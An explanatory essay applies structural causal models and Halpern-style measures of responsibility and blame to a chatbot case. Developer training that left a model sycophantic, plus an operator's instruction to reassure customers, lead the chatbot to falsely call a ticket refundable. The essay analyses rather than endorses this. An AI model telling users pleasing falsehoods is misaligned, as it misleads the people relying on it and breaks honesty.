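# Responsibility and blame shared by developer, operator and AI in structural causal models

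## The parties, the example and the causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Computer scientists and philosophers use these models to work out which events caused an outcome, and since the early 2000s they have also used them to define numerical measures of responsibility and blame. Most worked examples in that literature concern forest fires, elections and firing squads. In principle, the same measures apply when several parties to an AI system together mislead someone.

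A travel company runs a chatbot on its website. Before booking, a customer asks whether she can get her money back if her plans change, and the chatbot wrongly answers that the ticket is refundable. She believes the answer and books. The developer's training had left the underlying model prone to pleasing the people it talks to. The operator, which is the travel company, had instructed it to reassure customers. The AI, meaning the deployed model, produced the answer. How much of the customer's false belief is due to the training, how much to the instruction, and how much to the model's words?

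In a similar real case, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. According to its reply, Moffatt could claim the reduced rate up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Air Canada was the only respondent and supplied no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal had neither the need nor the means to divide responsibility for the error between whoever built the system and whoever configured it.

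Both background contributions in the refund example are realistic. Language models show sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what a user believes or implies even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training on human preference ratings can strengthen this tendency, while *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces most of it to earlier stages of training. The example refers only to "training", which covers both accounts. As for operators, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 websites with third-party chatbot plugins, many of them for customer service. It also notes that developers train models to prioritize the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, over the user's requests.

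### Variables and equations

Five variables describe the story. Each takes the value 1 or 0.

- T = 1: training left the model prone to please.
- I = 1: the operator told it to reassure customers.
- O = 1: it says the ticket is refundable.
- F = 1: the ticket is in fact non-refundable.
- B = 1: the customer holds the false belief.

The model's equations determine the values of endogenous variables, while the values of exogenous variables are set outside the model. F is exogenous because the fare rules were in place before the chat began. U1 and U2 are also exogenous, and stand for whatever led the developer to train the AI as it did and the operator to instruct it as it did, respectively. A context is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables, and the one of interest here sets U1, U2 and F to 1.

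Only endogenous variables can be causes (Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*). Making F exogenous therefore treats the fare rules as a background condition, as a forest fire investigator would treat the oxygen in the air.

Three equations are the same in every model: T = U1, I = U2, and B = O and F. The last means that the customer has a false belief exactly when the chatbot calls the ticket refundable and the ticket is not. Only the equation for O differs, and it has three versions.

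In the both-needed case, O = T and I, so the false statement occurs only when the model is especially eager to please and also has the instruction. A model without that eagerness would have followed the instruction by explaining the fare rules in a friendly way, and an eager model without the instruction would have quoted the rules correctly.

In the either-enough case, O = T or I. The training and the instruction are both present, and either alone would have produced the statement.

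The override case needs more machinery. Both are again present, but the instruction is what produces the statement, and the trained tendency would have produced it only if the instruction had not. Two extra endogenous variables record this: OI, for the statement arising from the instruction, and OT, for the statement arising from the trained tendency. The equations are:

- OI = I
- OT = T and not OI
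- O = OI or OT

When T and I are both 1, OI is 1, which keeps OT at 0. O has the same value as in the either-enough case for every combination of T and I, so the two cases differ only in the causal path to O.

Each equation works like an assignment in a programming language, so influence runs only from the right-hand side to the left. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving all the other equations unchanged. For example, a filter on the operator's website that blocks the false sentence sets O to 0, so B becomes 0, while T and I stay at 1. The usual notation is [O ← 0](B = 0), which reads "if O were set to 0, B would be 0". Because there are no loops among the variables, a context and a set of interventions always determine every value, which can be found by solving for T and I first, then O, then B.

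The equations are deterministic, although chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Halpern prefers to put random factors in the exogenous variables, because probabilistic equations make the later definitions much messier. A random draw that affected the chatbot's answer would then be part of the context.

The equations in a structural causal model express general causal knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires. The definition of a cause uses that knowledge to identify what caused a particular fire. Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, a 2001 conference paper that reappeared online in 2013, argue that this distinction keeps the definition from being circular, even though the model already contains causal relations. People may still disagree about which equations are right, and the answers depend on which variables the modeller includes.

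### Where the simple test fails

The obvious test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works well in the both-needed case. If we set T to 0, the chatbot never makes the false statement, so B is 0. The same happens if we set I to 0, so training and instruction are both causes.

The test fails in the either-enough case. The trained tendency and the instruction would each have produced the statement without the other, so neither passes, and the developer and the operator can each truthfully say that the customer would have been misled anyway. Yet she would have got the right answer if both had acted differently. The only event upstream of her belief that passes is O = 1, the chatbot's statement itself, so the test misses the part both companies played.

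The override case is worse in one respect, because the instruction that actually produced the statement also fails the test. Without the instruction, the trained tendency would have produced the same statement.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for idea but allowed the test to run under changed circumstances. In the form that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if it meets these conditions:

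- AC1. The event and the outcome both in fact happened.
- AC2. One can divide the endogenous variables into a group Z, which contains X, and a group W of all the others, and choose values for W, such that (a) with W at those values, some change to X makes the outcome disappear; and (b) with W at those values and X at its actual value, the outcome occurs, and it still occurs if one resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
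- AC3. No smaller set of events meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire. AC2 is the main condition. In it, Z is roughly the path along which the cause acts, and W contains the variables off that path.

In the either-enough case, we can test whether T = 1 is a cause by putting only I in W and setting it to 0, so that the operator gives no instruction. The statement then depends on the training. If T is 0, the customer gets the right answer, which satisfies (a). If T is 1, she is misled, and resetting O or B to 1 doesn't change that, so (b) is satisfied too. The training is therefore an actual cause of the false belief, and by the same argument so is the instruction.

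Part (b) is needed to handle pre-emption, where one potential cause produces the effect before another can. The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. Nearly everyone says that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not.

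A model with only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters) cannot give that result, because the two throws play identical roles in it and both come out as causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each rock hitting the bottle, where Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't. One can test whether Billy's throw was a cause by supposing that Suzy never threw. Part (a) then holds, since the bottle breaks only if Billy throws. But part (b) also requires the bottle to break when "Billy's rock hits" is reset to its actual value, 0, and the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit. Billy's throw therefore does not qualify as a cause, while Suzy's does.

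The override case has this structure, with the instruction as Suzy and the trained tendency as Billy. Showing that T = 1 is a cause would require setting I to 0, but then resetting OT to its actual value of 0 leaves no source for the statement. The instruction is therefore a cause of the customer's false belief, and the training is not.

Halpern concludes from pre-emption that anyone who claims one potential cause pre-empted another needs a variable that would have had a different value if the other had been the cause. In a murder trial, this might be the side where the bullet entered. For a chatbot, it would have to be a trace showing that the sentence came from the instruction. Whether anyone can obtain such a trace is an empirical question that the definition does not settle.

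### The modified form

The 2001 form lets one set the variables in W to values they never had, which turned out to be too permissive. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun but B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. The 2001 form counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it allows a setting in which B shoots and C does not. In the same way, a company could count as a cause of what a chatbot did for supplying something that nobody used. Halpern and Pearl tightened part (b) in 2005 to block this case, but other counterexamples followed. The 2005 change does not alter any verdict on the refund example.

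Halpern's 2015 modification is more drastic because it allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Part (b) is no longer needed, and AC2 requires only that a change to X would prevent the outcome while some set of other variables is held at its actual values.

The override case gives the same verdict with a shorter argument. With OT held at its actual value of 0, removing the instruction prevents the false statement, so I = 1 is a cause. No choice of variables to hold fixed makes the outcome depend on T.

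The result in the either-enough case does change under the modified form. If I is held at its actual value of 1, the statement appears whatever the training was like, so T = 1 is not a cause by itself, and neither is I = 1. Changing both together removes the false belief, so the pair is the cause and each member is only "part of a cause".

| | But-for test | 2001 form | Modified form |
|---|---|---|---|
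| Both-needed | T and I each a cause | T and I each a cause | T and I each a cause |
| Either-enough | neither T nor I | T and I each a cause | T and I only jointly |
| Override | neither T nor I | I only | I only |

The table omits the chatbot's statement, O = 1, because it would be a cause in every cell. Anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all the forms.

The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of Halpern's later book, *Actual Causality*, notes that he presents the modified form of the definition as the best. Halpern is more guarded in the 2015 paper, where he admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. One advantage of the older forms is that they call each sufficient contributor a cause outright, which is how most people would talk about the developer and the operator when either one is enough. The modified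 form is better at distinguishing that case from the one where both are needed.

Another of Halpern's examples shows how awkward the choice can be. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the modified form, only A is a cause. Under the older forms, B's status oddly depends on whether A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. B would typically count as a contributor in law, but the modified form alone doesn't give that result. Halpern suggests using degrees of responsibility and blame to handle such cases.

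### Cause, responsibility, blame, blameworthiness, intention

An event either is or is not an actual cause of an outcome. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, adds degrees of responsibility. An event bears less responsibility the more other things would have to change before the outcome depended on it. Blame also depends on what the agent believed, or should have believed, before acting. A doctor whose drug kills a patient has caused the death, but perhaps deserves no blame if he didn't know of the danger. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives it had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) include both in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Blameworthiness depends on how much another available action would have lowered the chance of the outcome, and on how burdensome that action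 would have been. Few people blame a man for not giving up his life to save a stranger. Intention depends on why the agent acted. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. On this account, a travel company did not intend customers' false belief about refunds if it would have written the same instruction even had the instruction not affected that belief.

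## Degree of responsibility

Under the 2001 definition, the training and the instruction are both causes, whether both were needed to harm the customer or either was enough. Yet one company acting alone could have saved the customer in the first case but not in the second. Chockler and Halpern proposed a numerical degree of responsibility that distinguishes such cases, and they explained it using elections.

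Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0. Each of the eleven voters is an actual cause of the win, but no single vote decided it. One voter's choice would decide the result only if five others switched to Mr. G, making the count 6–5. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. If the real count was 6–5, each of Mr. B's six voters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Mr. G's five voters have a degree of 0 because they did not cause Mr. B's win. If Mr. B won 1001–0, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

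### The definition

The degree of responsibility of an event X = x for an outcome, in a given model and context, is:

- 0 if X = x is not an actual cause of the outcome;
- 1/(k + 1) if it is, where k is the smallest number of variables in W that have to take values other than their actual ones for AC2 to hold.

A contingency is a choice of values for W, the variables off the causal path. W may include variables held at their actual values, but only changed variables count towards k, which matters in the override case. The contingency must satisfy both parts of AC2, so a setting that part (b) rules out cannot raise an event's score.

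One can think of k as a number of other repairs. Chockler, Halpern and Orna Kupferman applied the measure to checking computer programs. Suppose a program must at some point reach a state with a certain property, and it has three such states. Each scores 1/3, and the program would still meet its requirement if any two failed. The same reading usually works for bad outcomes. A score of 1/2 then means that removing this contribution does not prevent the outcome unless somebody also removes one other.

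### The three refund cases

In the both-needed case, the training, the instruction and the chatbot's statement each pass the but-for test. No other change is needed to make the false belief depend on any one of them, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

In the either-enough case, neither the training nor the instruction passes that test, even with other variables held at their actual values, so k cannot be 0. Setting I to 0 is enough to make the false belief depend on the training, so k = 1 and the training scores 1/2. By the same argument with T and I swapped, the instruction also scores 1/2. The statement still scores 1, because blocking it prevents the harm to the customer, whatever caused the statement.

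In the override case, T = 1 scores 0 because the training is not a cause there. The instruction scores 1. The false belief depends on the instruction only while OT stays at 0, but 0 is OT's actual value, so holding OT there does not count towards k.

That contingency is odd because it combines a model prone to please, no instruction and no false statement, although the case stipulates that the tendency would have produced one. Chockler and Halpern noticed the same oddity in the rock-throwing example, where Billy's perfectly aimed rock has to miss for no reason. They point to a refinement by Halpern and Pearl, in which only settings the modeller allows may serve as contingencies. If the modeller disallows the combination T = 1, I = 0, OT = 0, the only way to stop the trained tendency from producing the false statement is to set T itself to 0. That is one change, so the instruction's score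 drops to 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern think the restriction captures a significant intuition, but the unrestricted score also has some merit. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes holding variables at their actual values as a way to model causality along one path. On that view, holding them fixed only tests whether the instruction's own path to the statement was working, which it was. It does not mean imagining a sycophantic model that mysteriously fails to please. However, a score of 1 does not show that there was a backup. Dropping the instruction would not by itself have spared the customer, so 1/2 is the better score for anyone who wants to know whether it would have.

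| | T = 1 (training) | I = 1 (instruction) | O = 1 (statement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either-enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Override | 0 | 1, or 1/2 with allowable settings only | 1 |

Halpern later replaced the list of allowable settings with a ranking of situations by how normal they are, and counted only contingencies at least as normal as what really happened. This gives the modeller a great deal of power over which events count as causes. In one of his examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. The equations match the either-enough case, since the absence of poison or the presence of the antidote would be enough for survival. Poisoning coffee and adding an antidote to it are both abnormal. The contingency with poison and no antidote is therefore less normal than reality because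 of the poison, but more normal because there is no antidote. Halpern treats this contingency and reality as incomparable, so the antidote does not count as a cause.

Suppose that telling a chatbot to reassure customers is routine, while a tendency to please at the expense of the truth is a defect. The contingency with neither is again more normal in one respect, because the defect is absent, and less normal in another, because the routine instruction is absent. By the same reasoning, neither the training nor the instruction is a cause in the either-enough case, and both companies' scores drop from 1/2 to 0. Halpern admits that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a convenient normality ranking. The values in the table do not use a ranking.

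### Why the scores are not shares

The rows of the table add up to 3, 2 and 2 (or 1.5 in the override case with the restriction). In the 6–5 election, the winning voters' scores add up to 6. Halpern warns that the degree does not act like a probability at all, even though it lies between 0 and 1. It isn't a share either, so a score of 1/2 does not mean that the developer bears half of the total responsibility. Dividing each score by the total would make them sum to 1, but the results would then depend on how many events the modeller listed.

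Much of the excess comes from causal chains. In the both-needed case, the training contributes to the statement and the statement leads to the belief. The training and the statement both score 1 because breaking the chain at either point spares the customer. If we add the meeting at which a manager approved the instruction, or the browser that displayed the answer, those also score 1, provided the customer would have been spared without them. The score does not fall with distance, so it cannot express the common view that whoever acted last, or closest to the harm, is more responsible than someone further back.

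The scores also belong to events, not to agents. In the refund example, the last column of the table contains only 1s, but this does not mean that the AI is always at least as responsible as either company. O = 1 scores 1 only because everything the two companies contributed passes through that one false sentence. If the travel company had printed the same sentence in a brochure and the customer had relied on it, the sentence in the brochure would also score 1, even though nobody would hold the brochure responsible.

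When either company's contribution would have been enough alone, each company's score is half what it is when both contributions are needed, because the outcome would have occurred without its contribution. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this kind of reduction conflicts with a standard principle of American tort law.

### Chockler and Halpern's hard cases

The person who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election scores 1. So does each of the hundred people on the winning side of a 100–99 election, although any of them could fairly object that ninety-nine others voted the same way. The scores are equal because the measure counts only the changes needed before a vote becomes critical, and that number is zero in both elections. Similarly, the developer scores 1 in the both-needed case, just as it would if the training alone had misled the customer. Chockler and Halpern hoped to distinguish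 such cases with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the members of a group.

Chockler and Halpern describe two people who dump garbage on a porch that can bear only 999 pounds. One dumps 900 pounds and the other dumps 100, so the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which seems unfair to the one who dumped less. But under their definition, each person's degree is 1. Removing either load alone would have prevented the collapse, so each load passes the but-for test and no other changes are needed (k = 0). The degree would be 1/2 if the porch were so weak that either load could bring it down by itself.

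To give the bigger dumper more responsibility, they attach a weight to each variable and define the degree as

wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X)),

where wt(W) is the total weight of the variables one has to change, chosen to be as light as possible. If every weight is 1, this reduces to the original formula. On the porch as they describe it, however, one has to change nothing, so wt(W) is 0 and the formula gives 900/900 and 100/100. Both dumpers still score 1. On the weaker porch it does what they wanted, with 900/(100 + 900) = 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other.

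Weights would likewise change the developer's and operator's scores when either contribution is enough on its own, but leave them at 1 when both are needed. Somebody would also have to decide how much a tendency to please counts relative to an instruction to reassure, and there is no obvious scale for comparing them.

It isn't clear that weights should matter when both contributions are necessary. Halpern later considered an election in which one voter controls a block of 8 votes, a second controls 3, and a third controls 10. The first two back Mr. B, who wins 11–10. Halpern writes that many people would find it reasonable to give both of these voters a score of 1. The porch example has the same structure, with two unequal contributions that cross a threshold only together, but there the intuition is that the larger contributor is more responsible. The definition gives both contributors equal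 scores in each case, which matches the intuition about the election.

The third hard case comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's book on causation in the law. A throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken near a forest and starts a fire. As the fire is about to go out, B deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré regard only B as a cause. Chockler and Halpern answer that whether A is also a cause depends on the model. If B would have started a fire anyway, A is not a cause. If B acted only because he saw A's fire, both are causes, but A's degree of responsibility "is only 1/2".

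That last figure is also wrong. If B would not have acted without A's fire, then without A's cigarette there would be no small fire, no oil and no forest fire. The outcome depends on A's act with nothing else changed, so k = 0 and A scores 1. A would score 1/2 only if one other thing had to change before A's act made a difference. B also scores 1, because the fire would have gone out without the oil.

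The fire example shows why it matters whether one party's act depends on another's. In the refund models, I = U2, so the operator would have written its instruction whatever the training was like. If the operator had written it only because the model was already so soothing, the training's degree of responsibility in the either-enough case would be 1 instead of 1/2, because different training would have removed both sources of the false statement.

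The two slips are similar because, in each story, 1/2 is a natural answer if two people who bring about a harm together divide the responsibility between them. The formula instead measures how close an act is to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Halpern has since called the definition "admittedly a naive" one, and the section on it in his book *Actual Causality* is titled "A Naive Definition of Responsibility".

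He has also suggested replacements. One makes the score fall exponentially, as 1/2^k, so a voter in the 11–0 election would get 1/32 instead of 1/6. The refund example can't be used to choose between the two formulas, because k is always 0 or 1 in it and both formulas give the same score for those values.

Another suggestion is to count how many different changes would make an event critical. In the example with blocks of 8 and 3 votes, suppose both voters back Mr. B but the first can split his block. The second voter's 3 votes become decisive if the first splits 3–5, 4–4 or 5–3. Because one change is enough, the original definition gives the second voter a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and would do so even if he had one vote and the first voter had a thousand. The alternative gives him 3/8, because only three of the eight other ways the first voter could have voted make the second voter's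 block decisive. Halpern had not worked out the consequences of this version, though he thought that some variant might suit certain applications better.

### The degree under the modified definition

Halpern's modified definition of cause involves no changes to other variables, so the degree of responsibility has to count something else. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives an event a degree of 0 if it is not part of any cause, and 1/k otherwise. Here k is now the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables held fixed, with the cause and the fixed variables chosen to make k as small as possible.

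In the 11–0 election, any six voters together form a cause and nothing needs to be held fixed, so each voter again gets 1/6. In the both-needed case, the training, the instruction and the statement each still have responsibility 1, since each is a cause by itself. In the either-enough case, the cause is the pair of T = 1 and I = 1, so k = 2 and each company again gets 1/2.

Only the result for the override case changes. The instruction is a cause by itself, but only while OT stays fixed at 0. Counting one event and one fixed variable gives k = 2, so the instruction scores 1/2. The training still scores 0 and the statement 1. Because k includes fixed variables, the backup lowers the instruction's score without anyone having to declare a setting unreasonable. A second backup behind the first would lower it to 1/3. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm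 that returns causes along with their degrees. Its results for the rock-throwers match this pattern: 1/2 for Suzy's throw, 1/2 for her rock's hitting the bottle, and no causal role for Billy's throw.

This version works better for the refund example. It agrees with the original wherever the original is clear, and it settles the one table entry that depended on the modeller's sense of what is reasonable.

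### How hard the degree is to compute

The refund models have only four endogenous variables, or six in the override case, so they can be solved by hand. Finding k by brute force under the original definition means trying every combination in which each variable other than the candidate cause is left free, fixed at 0, or fixed at 1. There are at most 3^5 = 243 combinations with six variables, but about 69 trillion with thirty.

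Chockler and Halpern proved that the problem is hard in general. The difficulty comes from the form of AC2, which requires that there exist a contingency such that, for every way of resetting variables on the causal path, the outcome still occurs. Problems with this "there exists, such that for every" form make up a class called Σ2P, which computer scientists believe is harder than the better-known class NP, whose problems have solutions that are easy to check once found.

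One could find an event's degree of responsibility with an imaginary device that instantly answered Σ2P questions, by asking whether the degree was at least 1/8, then at least 1/4, narrowing the range with each question. The number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Chockler and Halpern showed that computing the degree is as hard as any problem solvable this way. If every variable has just two values, as in the refund models, a device that answers NP questions is enough.

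The modified definition makes it easier to check a cause but not to compute a degree of responsibility. *From Checking to Inference* (2020) explains why checking is easier. Showing that some change to the suspected events would prevent the outcome is an NP problem, and showing that no smaller set of events would do is a co-NP problem. Computing the degree of a single event also requires finding which other events belong in the cause with it. Alechina and colleagues proved that deciding whether an event's degree is at least 1/k is as hard as any problem in Σ2P.

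They also found that the degree is easier to determine in a large family of cases. A team plan assigns tasks to agents and says which tasks must come before which. In their example, one contractor lays cables for traffic signals and another then surfaces the road on top of them. An agent performs a task if earlier tasks have made it possible and the agent decides to do it. The equations for such a plan use "and" and "or" but never "not", so the model is called monotone. In a monotone model, deciding whether the degree is at least 1/k is only NP-complete, which means as hard as the hardest problems in NP. If each task has just one combination of earlier tasks that makes it possible, the equations don't need "or" either, and the degree can be computed in polynomial time.

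In these simplest plans, computing the degree only requires counting. If the plan succeeded, every contribution was necessary and has degree 1. If it failed, the only cause is the full set of missing contributions, and each of the k missing contributions has degree 1/k.

The both-needed case belongs to this simplest kind, because its equations contain only "and". The either-enough case adds an "or" and is still monotone. The override case is not monotone, because its equation OT = T and not OI contains a "not". Models of pre-emption cannot be monotone, because showing that something is a cause in these cases requires holding a variable fixed, which is never necessary in a monotone model. These results therefore do not simplify the analysis when one part of a system does not act because another already has.

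Alechina and colleagues also define a score for agents. For each cause of the failure, let k be the number of events in the cause plus the number of its fixed variables, and let m be the number of events in the cause that the agent controls. The agent's score is the largest value of m/k across all causes of the failure. In the refund example, each company controls only one variable, so this rule would not change the developer's or the operator's score.

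In the road works example, the degrees of responsibility can depend on whether the cable-layer was willing to work. Suppose the surfacing contractor must also do some preparatory work before anyone can lay the cables, and none of the three tasks gets done. If the cable-layer was unwilling too, the cause has three parts. The cable-layer scores 1/3 and the surfacing contractor, who failed to do two tasks, scores 2/3. If the cable-layer was willing but never got the chance, the cause has only two parts, both the surfacing contractor's, so the cable-layer scores 0 and the surfacing contractor scores 1. Nobody can observe whether the cable-layer was willing, because the preparatory work was never done. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents meant to do their work unless there is explicit evidence that they did not.

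## Degree of blame

When the developer trained the model, it did not know that this travel company would tell the chatbot to reassure customers, but its score of 1/2 in the either-enough case depends on that fact. The degree of blame accounts for the agent's uncertainty about such facts, which the degree of responsibility treats as settled.

### Averaging over what the agent thinks possible

Someone about to act can be uncertain about the facts or about how the world works. A doctor may not know whether a patient has high blood pressure, and may not know a drug's side effects either. In a structural causal model, the context settles the facts and the equations settle how the world works. Chockler and Halpern therefore describe an agent's epistemic state as a set K of pairs (M, u), each made up of a causal model M and a context u that the agent considers possible, together with a probability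 Pr for each pair. The degree of blame of setting X to x, for a given outcome, is

Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M with X ← x, u),

where the sum runs over all the pairs in K and dr is the degree of responsibility of X = x for the outcome. In other words, blame is the expected degree of responsibility.

Suppose Suzy is about to throw her rock and thinks four situations are equally likely. Billy may have broken the bottle already, his rock may hit at the same moment as hers, hers may hit first, or he may not throw at all. Under the original definition, her degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is 5/8. Under the modified definition, Billy's backup throw lowers her degree of responsibility in the third situation to 1/2, so her degree of blame drops to 1/2.

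The formula sets X to x in every situation, including those in which the agent would otherwise have done nothing. Halpern seems to overlook this in a forest-fire example. He gives equal probability to three situations: lightning strikes alone and one source of fire is enough; lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and one source is enough; or both happen and both are needed. The match's degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2 and 1, and he reports their average, 1/2, as the degree of blame. That average is right for an investigator who doesn't know whether anyone dropped a match. But for an arsonist about to drop one, doing so turns the first situation into the second. The degrees of responsibility are then 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so his degree of blame is 2/3.

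### The firing squad

Ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one of them has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If each thinks he has a one in ten chance of having the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

One measure can also be 1 while the other is 0. A marksman has responsibility 1 and blame 0 if his rifle holds the live bullet but he is certain it holds a blank, and responsibility 0 and blame 1 if it holds a blank but he is certain it holds the live bullet. Halpern therefore calls degree of blame a subjective notion.

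### Blame in the refund example

Before release, the developer doesn't know whether the operator will issue the instruction. Let q be the probability the developer assigns to I = 1, and take F = 1 as known.

In the both-needed case, the training's degree of responsibility is 1 if the operator issues the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, because then nobody is misled. The developer's degree of blame is therefore q. In the either-enough case, the training's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the operator issues the instruction and 1 if it doesn't, so the developer's degree of blame is q/2 + (1 − q), or 1 − q/2. If the developer thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the operator will issue the instruction, its degree of blame is 0.1 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

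The developer may also be unsure which equation for O is correct. If it considers these two structures equally likely whatever the operator does, its degree of blame is the average of the two figures, 0.525.

The operator's calculation is the same with the roles swapped. If the operator assigns a probability of 0.2 to T = 1, its blame for the instruction is 0.2 when both contributions are needed and 0.9 when either is enough. The table adds the override case, using the modified version of the degree of responsibility.

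| | Both-needed | Either-enough | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, 0.1 chance of I = 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Developer, 0.6 chance of I = 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Operator, 0.2 chance of T = 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The AI's blame depends on its uncertainty about the ticket. Let r be its credence that the ticket is non-refundable (whether a language model has credences at all is a separate question). If the ticket is non-refundable, the statement has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the false belief. If the ticket is refundable, the statement is true, so there is no false belief to be responsible for. The AI's blame is therefore r in all three cases. Saying "refundable" with r = 0.05 is an honest error with blame 0.05, while saying it with r = 0.95 is a knowing falsehood with blame 0.95. The degree of responsibility is 1 either way, so it does not distinguish them.

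### Expecting the worst of others

In the second row of the table, where the developer should have expected a 0.6 chance of the instruction, its blame rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in the both-needed case, as one would hope. Oddly, its blame falls from 0.95 to 0.7 in the either-enough case, so a developer that expects worse operators bears less blame for giving them a model prone to please.

A sufficient cause has a lower degree of responsibility when another sufficient cause is present, so expecting others to do harm means expecting one's own contribution to be redundant. When the developer is unsure of the structure, expecting worse operators raises its blame if it thinks the probability that both contributions are needed for the harm is above 1/3, and lowers its blame if that probability is below 1/3.

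Some people would accept the result. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) describes two assassins who both shoot a victim when either bullet would have been enough. The first is known to be reliable, while the second almost never shoots. The first therefore expects the victim to live unless he fires, and Beckers considers him more responsible. Beckers also cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people assigned more responsibility to the agent whose action was typical if either action was enough, and to the agent whose action was atypical if both were needed. Degree of blame follows the same pattern. If the first assassin gives the second a 0.1 chance of shooting, and the second gives the first a 0.9 chance, the first's degree of blame is 0.95 and the second's is 0.55. If both bullets were needed to kill, they would be 0.1 and 0.9.

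Reducing an agent's blame because it expects others to act badly is harder to accept when everyone expects this of everyone else. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider fishermen who all overfish, each justifiably believing that the rest will do so anyway. On their own measure, each fisherman's blameworthiness can be far below an equal share, which they find "somewhat disconcerting". Degree of blame doesn't fall as far. With two contributors, each sufficient to cause the outcome and certain that the other will contribute, it falls only to 1/2. But the developer's blame is still reduced, and it seems wrong that a company could achieve this by pointing out that it knew its customers were irresponsible.

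Degree of blame can even be lower for the worse of two actions. In another example from Beckers, a bomb explodes if switch A or switch B is on. If A is on, detonator 1 fires, and detonator 2 also fires unless B is on. If only B is on, detonator 3 fires. An assassin controls B and believes there is a 0.6 probability that A is on. Turning B on raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but it lowers the probability that his choice will be a cause of the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4. Beckers concludes that an agent should first minimise the probability of the outcome, and only then the probability of causing it.

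Degree of blame ranks this assassin's options correctly, but by a small margin. Turning the switch on gets 0.4 and leaving it off gets 0.3, because leaving it off would at most add a redundant detonator. If he gave the first switch a 0.8 chance of being on, turning his switch on would get 0.2 and leaving it off 0.4, so the action that guarantees the explosion would carry less blame. This reversal can't happen in the refund example, because the absence of the trained tendency or of the instruction never causes the false belief.

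### Actual beliefs, required beliefs and hindsight

A doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, unaware that it is dangerous for people with that condition, and the patient dies from it. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what he actually believed, because the drug kills in none of the situations he considered possible. But the medical literature documents the danger well, so a lawyer might argue that he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. His blame is high relative to the beliefs he would have had if he had done so. He has a third epistemic state after the death, when he may still think that something else killed the patient but considers the drug a much more likely cause than before. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these states as relevant, and Halpern describes the definition as agnostic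 between them.

Actual beliefs are a poor basis for blame when the agent is at fault for having them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a driver who has had several bottles of beer and sincerely thinks an accident unlikely. They would assess his blame using the probabilities he should have had. Even by this stricter test, a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father may well have a degree of blame of 0, although his degree of responsibility is 1, because nobody expects a small child to know better.

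This test can increase the AI's blame for its honest error. Suppose the operator had given the chatbot access to the fare rules, and it answered without consulting them. Its actual r might be 0.05, but the r it should have had is close to 1, so its blame relative to that r is also close to 1. In the either-enough case, the test has the strange effect that someone who wants to increase the developer's blame would have to argue that the developer should have expected operators to behave better.

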